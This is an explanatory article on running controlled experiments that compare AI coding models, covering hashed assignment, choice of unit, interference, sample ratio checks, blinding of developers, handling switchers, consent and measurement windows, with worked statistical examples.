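Google used hashing to assign developers in a large test of AutoCommenter, an earlier AI tool that reads code changes and comments where they depart from the company's coding guidelines. Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* that Google turned the tool on for about half of its developers in July 2023, chosen by the last few digits of a SHA256 hash of their email address. The researchers then checked that the groups were similar in size, tenure, seniority, programming languages and business units, and that none of the outcomes they planned to measure had differed between the groups before the test.

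The test found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments each review needed. Coding speed improved slightly. Google took this as evidence that the tool did no harm and released it to everyone in October.

The balance checks are worth copying, but the hash is less so. As Vijayvergiya and colleagues describe it, the hash used the email address without a salt, so any other experiment using the same digits of the hash would have had the same groups. An email address can also change during a test, for example when someone changes their name.

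### Request, session, developer or team

The company also has to choose which unit to assign, such as a request, session or team. The same hashing method works for any unit, because the text in step 1 can include that unit's identifier.

| Unit | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Very many units; each developer uses both models, so differences between people largely cancel | The model keeps changing; one model's code becomes the other's input; no way to compare a developer's whole week |
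| Session | One model for a whole conversation; still many units | Habits carry over between sessions; a better model may lead people to start more sessions |
| Developer | Consistent experience; can measure weekly output and changes in habits | Fewer units; differences between developers add noise; colleagues in different groups still interact |
| Team | Keeps most shared code, reviews and advice within one group | Far fewer units; teams differ a lot; a few large teams can dominate |

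Changing the unit also changes what the test measures. Bakshy and colleagues give the example of a Facebook experiment that hides the comment box under some posts. Hiding it on a random 5% of the posts each person sees measures the effect on comments on a single post. If the experiment instead hides every box for 5% of people, the result also includes any change in how many posts they read. Similarly, a request-level test of a coding model measures how developers react to one suggestion from the candidate while they are using a mixture of both models. It can't show whether they would come to trust the candidate and give it larger tasks.

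Randomising requests is reasonable for a change whose effect ends with the request, such as a new way of drawing an edit on the screen. It may also be the only option when users have no stable identity. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes an advertising test in which the company assigned people with a persistent identifier by hash, but had to randomise each request from people who had opted out of tracking. When a test will decide which model to deploy, it is usually best to randomise by developer. An agent that works on a task over many messages should at least keep the same model until the task is finished.

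### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, each unit receives both conditions in turn. Half of the developers might use the candidate in week one and the production model in week two, while the other half do the reverse. Each developer's results with one model can then be compared with their own results with the other. Because half of the developers use each model in any given week, a holiday in week two affects both models equally.

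The gain in precision from a crossover depends on how consistent each developer is from week to week. Suppose *n* developers take part, the variance between developers in a week is σ², and the correlation between one person's two weeks is ρ. An ordinary one-week test with *n*/2 developers per group estimates the difference with variance 4σ²/*n*. A two-week crossover estimates it with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. With ρ = 0.7, the crossover's variance is 15% of the ordinary test's, so it would need 15% as many developers for the same precision, although each would take part for twice as long.

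This calculation assumes that the first model has no effect on the second week, but developers keep the habits they formed, and the code the first model wrote is still in their files. Discarding the first few days after the switch reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. The switch also gives every developer a chance to notice that their assistant has changed.

A company can instead use a crossover to check the result of an ordinary test. In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), the team tested a video-recommendation model for a month, then swapped the two groups for two weeks. The effects had the same direction and a similar size in both periods, so an existing difference between the groups probably doesn't explain them.

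### When to stratify

Simple random assignment can leave the groups somewhat unbalanced. Stratified assignment prevents this for chosen characteristics. For example, the company can sort developers by main programming language and randomise separately within each language.

Stratifying developers before assigning them is rarely worth the trouble in a large test. If 10% of 29,000 developers mainly write Kotlin, simple randomisation will usually put between 1,397 and 1,503 of those 2,900 in each group, making up about 9.6% to 10.4% of the group. An analyst can adjust for a difference that small afterwards. Bakshy and colleagues note that the advantage of stratifying beforehand over adjusting afterwards shrinks with the square of the sample size. Stratifying also requires a list of participants before the test begins, whereas hashing can assign people as they arrive.

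Stratification helps small experiments more than large ones. *Echoes of AI* (2025), which studied how AI assistance affects the later maintenance of code, stratified participants by whether they already used AI, so that users and non-users were equally represented in the first task. Tests that randomise teams often have few teams to assign, even when they involve thousands of people. Stratifying by team size spreads the largest teams across both groups. If five of a company's teams are much larger than the rest, tossing a coin for each team will put at least four of the five in the same group 38% of the time.

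Microsoft uses another method, called Seedfinder. Before a test, it tries a few hundred seeds, which play the same role as salts, and calculates how much the resulting groups differ on past data. It then uses the seed that produces the fewest significant differences. This balances many metrics at once, but the team must choose the seed before the test starts, because trying different seeds after seeing the results would let the team choose the result it wanted.

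### When developers affect one another

The usual analysis assumes there is no interference, meaning that one developer's results don't depend on which model their colleagues have. Software teams routinely break this assumption. A control developer may edit code that the candidate model wrote for a colleague, feed that code to the production model as context, or copy a colleague's way of prompting. Google's developer-tools researchers say in *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) that keeping groups separate is an engineering challenge, and that running an experiment can change the results in both groups.

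Interference can bias the estimate in either direction. If the candidate writes clearer code and control developers benefit from it too, the test will underestimate the improvement. The test can overestimate the improvement if the candidate leads people to submit more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered developers to double their output with AI, and found that the demand for code review outgrew reviewers' capacity. In an A/B test, extra code from the treatment group would delay control developers' reviews as well. Part of the treatment group's apparent advantage would disappear once everyone had the new model, because everyone would be submitting more code to the same reviewers.

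Some evidence suggests that these effects are small for the number of pull requests. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) found that a developer's Copilot use predicted 20–40% more pull requests of their own but only 1–2% more from their teammates. The study was observational, and it used the teammates' figure to rule out shared deadlines as an explanation, not to measure interference. Helpful and harmful effects on teammates could also have cancelled out. Still, a difference between two models will probably affect colleagues less than the difference between heavy and light use of an assistant. A later section covers how coding agents spread between colleagues at Microsoft.

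Meta's experiments on code review show how the choice of unit affects this problem. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers et al., 2023) reports tests of three changes to a tool that suggests reviewers for a code change, which Meta calls a diff. The first experiment randomised 82,000 diffs individually, so the same author could get the old recommender on one diff and the new one on the next. The paper calls this a crossover design, although chance decides the order. One of the top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time with the new recommender, up from 59% with the old one. Randomising diffs made sense here because a suggested name probably has little effect on the author's next diff.

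The second experiment tested a recommender that ranked less busy reviewers higher. This time they randomised 28,000 authors, each of whom kept one recommender throughout. The recent workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 18%, but the time diffs spent in review did not change significantly. Randomising authors didn't fully separate the two groups, because both shared the same reviewers. If treatment authors stopped asking the busiest reviewers, those reviewers had more time for control authors' diffs, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

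In the third experiment, with 12,500 authors, the tool named an individual reviewer for diffs that authors had sent only to a team. Time in review fell by 11.6%. When one developer objected that this might take time away from other diffs, Rigby and colleagues checked the diffs that already had a named reviewer and found no significant change in their review times. They gave no confidence interval, so a small delay remains possible. Coding-model tests would also benefit from checking work that the treatment doesn't target but could harm.

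Individual randomisation also allows a direct check for interference. By chance, some control developers will have mostly treatment teammates and others hardly any. If these two groups work differently even when they are on teams of the same size, their teammates' model is probably affecting them.

### The cost of assigning whole teams

Assigning whole teams to treatment or control keeps most interference within one group, and works best when people mainly collaborate within their teams. Otherwise, the company could form clusters from records of who reviews whose code. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) uses graph clustering, which groups people by their connections, to contain this kind of interference on social networks.

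The price is precision. Members of a team work on the same project with the same deadlines, so eight teammates provide less information than eight unrelated developers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are:

ICC = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams).

It is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. For teams of equal size *m*, assigning whole teams multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

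design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

With teams of 8 and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. A test with 29,000 developers is as precise as one with 29,000 / 1.35, or about 21,500, assigned individually. Even a small ICC greatly reduces precision when the clusters are large. With departments of 100 and the same ICC, the design effect is 5.95, and the 29,000 developers are equivalent to only about 4,900. Uneven cluster sizes also increase the design effect. If team sizes average 8 with a standard deviation of 8, it rises from 1.35 to about 1.75.

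LinkedIn's business customers want all their employees to see the same product, so LinkedIn has to assign whole contracts to treatment or control, and these range from a handful of users to more than 10,000. According to *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (Ba, Garg and colleagues, 2025), assigning contracts can make the variance at least a hundred times larger than in a test that randomises individual users. A company selling a coding assistant to other businesses may face the same demand.

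Ba and colleagues also found that LinkedIn's analysts often calculated the variance as if users on the same contract were independent. Analysts make the equivalent mistake in a developer-randomised test, where each developer is a cluster, if they treat every suggestion as a separate unit. With 200 suggestions per developer and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the true standard error is about 4.6 times the calculated one.

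For a company comparing two similar models, individual assignment is usually the better choice, because interference between developers is probably small and assigning whole teams is certain to reduce precision. Team assignment makes more sense when the candidate model could change how a team works together, for example by submitting many changes on its own. If the company is unsure, it can randomly choose which teams to assign whole and which to split between treatment and control. A clear gap between the treatment effects estimated from the two sets of teams would suggest interference.

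### Logging exposure and checking the split

Some developers won't use the assistant during the test. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (eBay, 2022) distinguishes users assigned to a group from those triggered, meaning those who visited the site. Excluding people the treatment couldn't have affected reduces noise, but the exclusion rule must work identically in both groups.

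For a coding model, a safe rule is to include developers from their first request during the test, because the client sends it before either model has answered. Including only developers who saw at least one suggestion could bias the comparison, since a faster model will show suggestions to more people. In Meta's first experiment, the new reviewer recommender was much faster than the old one and produced recommendations for 41,692 diffs, against 38,247. Diff authors clicked on a recommended reviewer 27.4% more often in total, but only 16.9% more often per diff with recommendations. Analysing only those diffs would have compared different sets of work and missed part of the gain.

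Before reading any results, the analyst checks for a sample ratio mismatch. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the test that LinkedIn uses. If *n*ₜ and *n*꜀ are the observed group sizes and *E*ₜ and *E*꜀ the expected ones, then

χ² = (*n*ₜ − *E*ₜ)² / *E*ₜ + (*n*꜀ − *E*꜀)² / *E*꜀.

Suppose a company meant to split 29,000 developers equally, with 14,500 in each group. If the groups instead have 14,700 and 14,300, the chi-squared statistic is 200² / 14,500 + 200² / 14,500, or about 5.5, which has a p-value of about 0.02. If they have 14,800 and 14,200, the statistic is 12.4 and the p-value is about 0.0004. That second split is about 51% to 49%, which would be no cause for concern in a test with 290 developers, but with 29,000, chance produces a gap at least that large only about once in 2,300 tests.

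Companies use a much stricter threshold for this check than the usual 0.05. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* sets it at 0.0005, and Spotify's *sample ratio mismatch* page sets it at 0.001. The first split passes and the second fails at either threshold. Microsoft argues that checking every experiment at 0.05 would hold up one healthy test in twenty, while a threshold of 0.0005 misses few real faults because their p-values are usually far lower. Spotify justifies its strict threshold by saying that missing a real fault is worse than investigating a false alarm, but that is a reason for a looser threshold.

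Alibaba published its group sizes, 2,895 agents in treatment and 3,045 in control, so readers can check the split themselves. If the company intended an equal split, a chi-squared test gives χ² = 3.8 and p ≈ 0.05, which is not alarming.

The p-value is valid only if the analyst runs the test once. Checking the split every day raises the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a version of the test designed for repeated checking.

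### What causes a mismatch

Mismatches are common. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its tests, more than a hundred times what chance alone would produce at its threshold. The causes can arise at any stage:

| Stage | Typical cause | How it could happen with a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Faulty hashing or identifiers; effects left over from an earlier test | A change of account system gives some developers a new identifier |
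| Running the test | The treatment changes who appears in the data; one group grows faster than the other | The candidate's client crashes before it can log anything |
| Processing logs | Bad joins or filters | A filter for automated traffic removes developers who run many agents |
| Analysis | A selection rule that depends on the treatment | The analyst keeps only developers who accepted a suggestion |

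A mismatch between the planned and actual split matters because the missing people usually differ from those who remain. Microsoft's news site MSN tested a carousel with 16 items instead of 12, and engagement appeared to fall. The split was also wrong, because some users had clicked through the longer carousel so much that a filter classified them as bots and removed them. After correcting this, the team found that the longer carousel increased engagement.

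To find the cause, Microsoft checks whether the mismatch is confined to one segment, such as a single browser, whether it was there from the start, and whether it disappears when the analysis includes everyone assigned. If it disappears, the selection rule is probably at fault, and the analyst can use the full groups until someone fixes it. Collecting more data won't remove the mismatch, because a systematic fault persists.

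Team-level tests also need a check on the number of active users in each team. At LinkedIn, the ordinary check on contracts found no problems, because almost every contract had at least one active user whatever the treatment did. But a bad feature can drive away the less interested users on each contract, which raises the average per active user. Ba and colleagues therefore compare the number of active users per contract between the groups, after adjusting for the number before the test. With this check added, about 7% of LinkedIn's tests showed a mismatch. A poor coding model could cause the same problem if it made some members of each team turn the assistant off.

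### A/A tests

An A/A test runs the whole procedure but gives both groups the same model, so any systematic difference between them must come from the experimental system. Wish discovered its faulty assignment method this way.

The easiest way to check the planned analysis is to run it on old data. An analyst splits the developers in last month's logs into two groups, using 1,000 different salts, and runs the analysis on each split. About 50 of the 1,000 splits should show a significant difference at the 5% level. If 150 do, the standard errors are too small, possibly because the analysis treats suggestions from the same developer as independent.

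The company has to run a live A/A test to find faults that old logs can't reveal, such as one group's servers being slower. This test runs the production model on both sets of servers that the real test will use.

A third version compares the actual groups over a period before the test, as Google did with AutoCommenter. Microsoft calls this a retrospective A/A analysis. It describes an Edge browser test of a new internal storage format. Users shouldn't have been able to notice the change, but engagement fell with a p-value of 0.01. If the groups had already differed in the same way before the test, an unlucky split would be the likely explanation. This check is only suggestive, because with enough metrics a few will differ before any test.

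## Keeping developers unaware of which model they have

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they may behave differently afterwards if developers know which model they have. Developers who know they have the new model may expect more of it, save harder tasks for it and rate it more generously. Those who know they have the old one may put less effort into using it, or try to switch, as some control users in Google's blind test did. If developers don't know which model they have, their expectations should affect both groups about equally.

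Blinding is easy to confuse with allocation concealment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, distinguishes concealment, which keeps the people who enrol participants from knowing the next assignment, from blinding, which withholds the assignment after it has been made. Hashing provides most of the concealment automatically because nobody enrols developers by hand, but blinding takes more work.

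### How much expectations matter

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help. Those who believed they had help expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. This correlation is weak evidence that expectations improve performance, since people who are good at puzzles also have reason to expect a good score.

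Warning developers that the new model might be worse probably wouldn't offset their optimism. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, told participants that a sham AI would either improve or worsen their performance at telling letters apart. On average, participants did better with the sham AI under either description, and in a replication the negative description did not change participants' expectations. Both studies compared a supposed AI with no AI, so the difference in expectations between two real models may well be smaller.

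Medical trials without blinding usually report larger effects than blinded ones, although some reviews have found no difference. According to the CONSORT guide, blinding matters most when the outcome is partly subjective. Developers' beliefs about which model they have can affect whether they accept a suggestion, and affect their satisfaction ratings even more, but can't change how fast a server responds.

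Announcing a new model would create some enthusiasm for it even if it were bad, so including that enthusiasm in the test wouldn't help the company choose between models. This is a response to the argument that blinding makes the test less realistic because the company will announce the new model when it launches.

### Who can be blind, and how

To keep developers blind, the company gives both groups the same interface, model label and announcements. If the assistant normally displays the model's name, the company can show both groups a neutral label such as "default model", because leaving the old name on the candidate model would be false. The company should also assign models to developers on its servers, because developers could easily find a setting stored on their own machines.

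Support staff who know which model a developer has can reveal it by accident or treat that developer's complaints differently, so they can work from a request number that doesn't show the group. Someone still needs to be able to look up the model quickly if it introduces a security fault. The CONSORT guide warns against using one fixed code for each group, such as A and B, because anyone who learns one participant's model can then work out everyone else's.

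Analysts who know which group is which may choose favourable outcomes or time periods, or find reasons to remove inconvenient participants. In the trial reported in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, one employee held the key to the group labels until the analysis was complete. A company could do the same, and use a separate person or an automatic alert to detect harm. Hiding the labels only works if the data don't reveal the groups. A large difference in response time would reveal them, so the analyst should set the rules for exclusions and outliers before seeing that data.

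A report should state who was blinded instead of using the term "double blind". The CONSORT guide cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, which found 18 different combinations of people who were blinded. In about one in five of those trials, participants, healthcare providers or data collectors knew the assignments.

### How the assignment leaks

An identical interface isn't enough if the models behave differently. The table lists common leaks and possible responses.

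| Leak | How it reveals the group | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One model answers noticeably sooner | Use equivalent servers; consider adding a delay, as discussed below |
| Writing style | One model writes longer comments or uses more headings | Give both models the same formatting instructions, but don't try to remove every difference |
| Knowledge of internal libraries | Only one model gets the company's own imports right | Accept the leak, because hiding this knowledge would remove the benefit under test |
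| Error messages and limits | A message contains the model's name, or one model has a lower usage limit | Use common wording and the same limits |
| Direct questions | A developer asks the assistant which model it is | Have both models reply that they can't disclose this during the test |
| Colleagues | Two developers compare answers to the same prompt | Ask about this when checking the blinding; consider assigning whole teams |

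Coding style can identify a model quite accurately. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) provides 32,000 C programs by eight models for training software to recognise which model wrote a program. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers* (2026), Bisztray and colleagues built a classifier that was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a piece of code.

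Related models are harder to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen-2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A test of a fine-tuned model against its original version is probably closer to this case. These classifiers also trained on many labelled examples, which developers don't have. But developers have months of experience with the production model, so they may notice that something has changed without knowing what.

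### Whether to equalise speed

Speed is the hardest clue to deal with because it may also be part of the improvement. In the first of Meta's code-review experiments, both recommenders had the same interface, so Rigby and colleagues describe the treatment as blinded. But the 90th-percentile delay fell from 4.43 seconds with the old recommender to 0.3 seconds with the new one, and a code author who got both could notice the difference. The new recommender was also more accurate, so the experiment can't show how many of the extra clicks came from its speed.

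A speed advantage that will last after launch is part of the treatment, so the company should normally keep it. Delaying the candidate's answers would make the groups harder to tell apart, but the company would then be testing a slower product than the one it plans to release.

A company that wants to know why the candidate is better can add a third group, which receives the candidate with an artificial delay. Suppose developers accept an average of 50 suggestions with the production model, 51 with the delayed candidate and 53 with the candidate at full speed. The estimated gain is then 2% from better suggestions and about 4% from speed. The delayed candidate's response times should match the production model's in both average and spread, because developers notice unusually slow or fast answers. Splitting the same number of developers three ways instead of two makes the standard error of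 each comparison about 22% larger.

In the Copilot experiment described earlier, accepted suggestions changed by −4.66% ± 11.87 when the teams removed the 200-millisecond cache delay. That interval runs from a loss of about 17% to a gain of about 7%, so the experiment doesn't show that small differences in speed are safe to ignore.

### Checking whether blinding held

The company can check the blinding by asking developers in both groups which model they think they have. If the groups are equal in size and the guesses are unrelated to the assignment, about half should be right. Suppose 200 developers in each group reply, and 120 in the treatment group and 90 in the control group guess that they have the candidate. The other 110 control developers are right, so 230 of the 400 guesses are correct, or 57.5%. The standard error under chance is 2.5 percentage points, so this result is three standard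 errors above 50%.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, suggest comparing the guesses in the two groups directly:

blinding index = share of treatment group guessing "candidate" − share of control group guessing "candidate".

In the example, the index is 60% − 45% = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. An index of 0 means the guesses don't depend on the real assignment, and 1 means everyone guesses correctly. If the same proportion of each group knows its model for certain, and everyone else guesses in the same way, the index equals that proportion, which would be 15% here.

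Comparing each group separately with 50% can be misleading, because most people may hope or assume that they have the new treatment. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 of the 44 patients who received acupuncture thought they had received it, as did 36 of the 45 who received the sham treatment. The index was −0.05, with an interval of −0.22 to 0.12, which gives no sign that patients could tell which treatment they had, although the acupuncture group's result alone would look like a serious failure of blinding.

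Petroff and colleagues also advise against offering "I don't know" as an answer. In another trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another, apparently because staff dealt with patients differently. Requiring a guess avoids this problem, although some people may then skip the question.

Even a forced guess is difficult to interpret, because developers may guess correctly after noticing that the candidate's suggestions are better, which is the effect the test is supposed to measure. For this reason, the CONSORT guide does not include tests of blinding among its reporting requirements. Participants in the laser-therapy trial were asked to explain their guesses, and developers could be asked to do the same. "The answers arrived faster" or "a colleague told me" would suggest a flaw in the blinding, while "it understood my code" would suggest that the developer had noticed better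 suggestions.

Petroff and colleagues recommend asking participants early which treatment they think they have, before it has had much effect but after leaks have had time to appear. But in a coding test, the question itself may prompt developers to look for clues. The company could ask a small random sample of each group after a day or two, and the rest only when the test ends.

### The Copilot perception survey

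Asking developers whether they noticed an improvement is different from checking whether they know which model they have, and it needs answers from both groups. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a survey sent to about 200 of the most active users in the treatment group of an internal experiment in the summer of 2026. The users, who knew they were taking part in an experiment, were asked to compare the quality of suggestions from 29 July to 4 August with previous weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference, 3 reported an improvement and none reported a decline.

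These answers can't show whether the treatment group was happier than the control group, because nobody surveyed the control group. Some control users might also have reported an improvement, perhaps because they had easier work that week or expected an experiment to bring something better. The respondents also relied on memory, and people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't.

The survey also had only 25 respondents, 3 of whom reported an improvement. Treating them as a random sample, the Copilot teams calculate a 95% interval of 2.5% to 31.2% for the share of users who would report one. Even if the teams had surveyed 25 control users and none had reported an improvement, the difference would have had a p-value of about 0.23.

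The written comments were more useful. Six respondents described editor problems, such as suggestions intercepting the Tab or Enter key. The teams could investigate these problems without comparing the groups. To compare opinions of the models, the teams would have needed to send both groups the same questions at the same time, without revealing who had which model.

### Developers who switch models

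Some developers may obtain the other group's model despite these precautions. The main analysis should still count them in the group the company assigned them to, because those who switch are unlikely to be typical.

Suppose the two models are equally good. In each group, 10% of developers are heavy users who accept 95 suggestions a week, and the rest accept 45, so both groups average 50. All the heavy users in the control group find a way to use the candidate. The table shows the results of three methods of analysis.

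| Method | Mean for candidate | Mean for production model | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group by assignment | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Exclude the switchers | 50 | 45 | +11% |
| Group by the model used | 54.1 | 45 | +20% |

Only the first method gives the right answer, because the other two undo the random assignment.

Analysis by assignment has a cost when the models really do differ. Let the true effect be *d*, the same for everyone, and suppose 10% of control developers obtain the candidate for the whole test. The control mean then rises by 0.1*d*, so the measured difference is

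*d* − 0.1*d* = 0.9*d*.

A true improvement of 4% would appear as about 3.6%. The number of developers needed for a given power is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, so it rises by a factor of 1 / 0.9² = 1.23. A test that needed 10,000 developers would need about 12,300. If 5% of the treatment group also went back to the production model, the measured effect would be 85% of the true one and the factor would be 1.38.

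If the analyst can tell from the server logs how many people switched, they can divide the measured difference by 0.9 to estimate the undiluted effect. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't recover the lost power. The correction assumes that the assignment affects developers only through the model they use. If the people who benefit most from the candidate are the ones who switch, the measured effect for the whole group will be less than 90% of the true average.

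Dilution is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority test because it can help an inferior model pass. With 10% switching, a true loss of 5.5% would appear as just under 5%. The company should therefore set a limit on switching before the test begins and report the corrected estimate beside the main one.

### Testing people without telling them

Many people object to companies experimenting on them without notice. Customers pay for a tool they rely on, and a worse model could slow their work. Employees may find it hard to refuse to take part, and may worry that their managers will see the data.

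Customers can object when they discover a test. In April 2026, Anthropic tested removing its coding agent, Claude Code, from the cheaper Pro plan. The programmer Simon Willison, who was paying $200 a month for a higher plan, criticised a "testing" culture in which even bad ideas are worth trying in case they turn out well. He also teaches people to use coding agents and wanted to use a tool his students could afford. Customers in a model test could likewise have made plans that depend on the current model's quality.

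Companies that don't test a new model often give it to everyone without knowing whether it is better. If the model is bad, a test exposes fewer people to it and makes the problem easier to detect. This argument for testing is convincing when the company doesn't know which model is better. It is weaker when the company expects the new model to be slightly worse but cheaper, because the treatment group then bears the risk while the company saves money.

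Medical trials suggest that telling participants about a test doesn't ruin it, though some people argue that it would. Patients routinely consent to a trial without learning which treatment they will receive. Similarly, a company can tell all its users that it sometimes compares models, what data it collects and how long a test usually lasts, without revealing anyone's group. This notice might make developers pay more attention to the assistant, but it would do so in both groups. If the notice is only a sentence in the terms of service, almost nobody may read it.

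An opt-out gives people more control. The company should offer it before assignment, so that those who opt out are in neither group. People should probably also be able to leave during the test, but the group with the worse model may then lose more of its members. The company should analyse those who leave as part of their assigned group if they have agreed to the use of their data, and report how many left each group. The results may not apply to people who opted out, but that is a reasonable trade-off for letting them decide.

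Meta also reviews the design of each internal experiment to make sure it won't harm participants, normally gives researchers only group averages, and deletes identifiable data after 90 days in most cases. It announces changes to employees when it rolls them out, and one such announcement led to the complaint about review times that Rigby and colleagues investigated. But these announcements don't cover candidates that failed. A company could publish a short notice after every test, with the dates and what it compared, and let participants look up which model they had.

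## Choosing the measurement window

The measurement window is the period whose data enter the analysis. It is often shorter than the test, because the company may introduce the candidate gradually, leave out the first few days, or wait for developers to finish their work after the window closes.

### The shortest useful window

A window should cover whole weeks, because developers do different work on different days. A test from Monday to Wednesday compares the models fairly on those days, since both groups get the same days. But if developers write most of their new code early in the week and fix small faults on Fridays, that test will make a candidate that is only good at new code look better than it is.

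Most of the Copilot experiments ran for at least 7 days, some for 14, and the shortest ran for 5. The Copilot teams chose these lengths to capture sustained use and to make the results less sensitive to the day of the week. A five-day test misses two days of the week, which matters little if they are a weekend. If a company's teams plan their work in two-week cycles, 14 days is the natural minimum.

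Short tests also over-represent frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. In a test of a coding assistant, a developer who uses it on one day in ten, at random, has a 52% chance of appearing within 7 days and 77% within 14.

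Under fairly mild assumptions, this bias is inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves it. The bias cancels out when the metric is the relative change in total acceptances per developer, as long as the model doesn't affect which developers appear in the test. The missing developers would have added nothing to either total, so including them would lower both means by the same proportion. The bias remains in metrics that average each developer's own rate, such as the mean acceptance rate.

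The window also needs to be long enough for the outcome to occur. Developers accept or dismiss a suggestion within seconds, but may take days to submit the code. Extra days also make the estimate more precise, though often only slowly, as Li and Yu (2024) found in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*.

### Working days, holidays and freezes

The plan should specify whether the window is measured in calendar days or working days. Google's test ran for seven working days, which take at least nine calendar days, whereas a seven-calendar-day window normally contains only five working days.

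A public holiday reduces the amount of data but doesn't favour either model. If only one country has the holiday, that country's developers count for less in the result. The company can replace the lost day with the same weekday of the following week.

Release freezes, when a company stops most changes to its live systems, disrupt tests that measure code submissions. Developers may keep writing code but submit little of it, so a test can measure accepted suggestions but not submissions. When the freeze ends, they submit a backlog that they may have written before the test began. These tests should avoid both the freeze and the days just after it.

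### Ramping up

Giving an untested model to half of all developers on the first day is risky, so companies usually start with a small share and increase it in stages, which they call ramping up. Microsoft describes going from 1% of traffic to 5% and then 10%, often after a trial on its own staff. It warns that results from staff may not apply exactly to other users.

Companies can easily spend too long on the early stages of an experiment. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that the average LinkedIn experiment had four stages of about six days each. Teams spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although the smaller stage was mainly useful for catching serious faults. Staying small can also be riskier. If a change lowers revenue by 1%, testing it on 10% of users for two weeks costs more than testing it on 50% for two days, and at LinkedIn only the larger test would detect the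 loss. Xu and colleagues advise moving to the full split as soon as the risk looks small, then staying there for at least a week.

Including data from the ramp can bias the result if the ratio between the groups changes during it. Suppose the two models are equally good, and developers join the test when they first use the assistant. Frequent users mostly join in the first stage, when 10% of new participants get the candidate, and occasional users mostly join in the second, when 50% do.

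| Stage | Developers who join | Suggestions each accepts | Treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 frequent users | 60 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 occasional users | 20 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Pooling the stages gives an average of 26.7 accepted suggestions in the treatment group and 45.7 in the control group. The candidate appears 42% worse only because its group contains fewer frequent users. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* describes this error, a case of Simpson's paradox, as an easy way to pick the wrong winner. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) reproduces it in a simulation of two million visitors to a fantasy football site. Raising the new version's share of visitors from 10% to 50% halfway through made the worse version look better.

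Keeping the two groups the same size at every stage prevents the problem. For example, the company can put 1% of developers in each group, then 10% in each, and leave everyone else outside the test. If the ratio has already changed, the analyst can compare the groups within each stage and average the differences, weighted by the number of developers who joined in that stage. Using only developers who joined in the last stage is simpler, but that sample will include too few frequent users.

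A company with a list of eligible developers can instead use the ramp only to look for faults, and start the measurement window for everyone on the day the full split begins. A few treatment developers will already have used the candidate for several days, but if they are 1% of all developers, they make up only 2% of the treatment group.

### Novelty, learning and carryover

The effect of a new model can change as developers get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty, an initial interest that fades, from primacy, a form of learning in which use gradually increases as people adopt the change. Blinding removes the excitement of an announcement, but developers can still react to differences they notice and may carry over habits from the previous model.

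| Cause | Example with a coding model | How the daily effect changes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Developers accept unusually long suggestions until they find out how much correction these need | Starts high, then falls to a steady level |
| Learning | Developers discover that the candidate can handle larger tasks | Starts low, then rises |
| Carryover | Developers still ignore the kinds of suggestion that the old model got wrong | Starts near zero, then moves up or down towards the lasting effect |

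These patterns can look alike, but if the effect falls from a clear gain to a smaller one, novelty is the likely cause. If it starts at zero and becomes a loss, developers may have trusted the candidate at first because the old model was good.

A short-lived increase in a metric can make a bad change look good. Microsoft tested replacing a button on msn.com that opened Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking because they were confused and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the test early.

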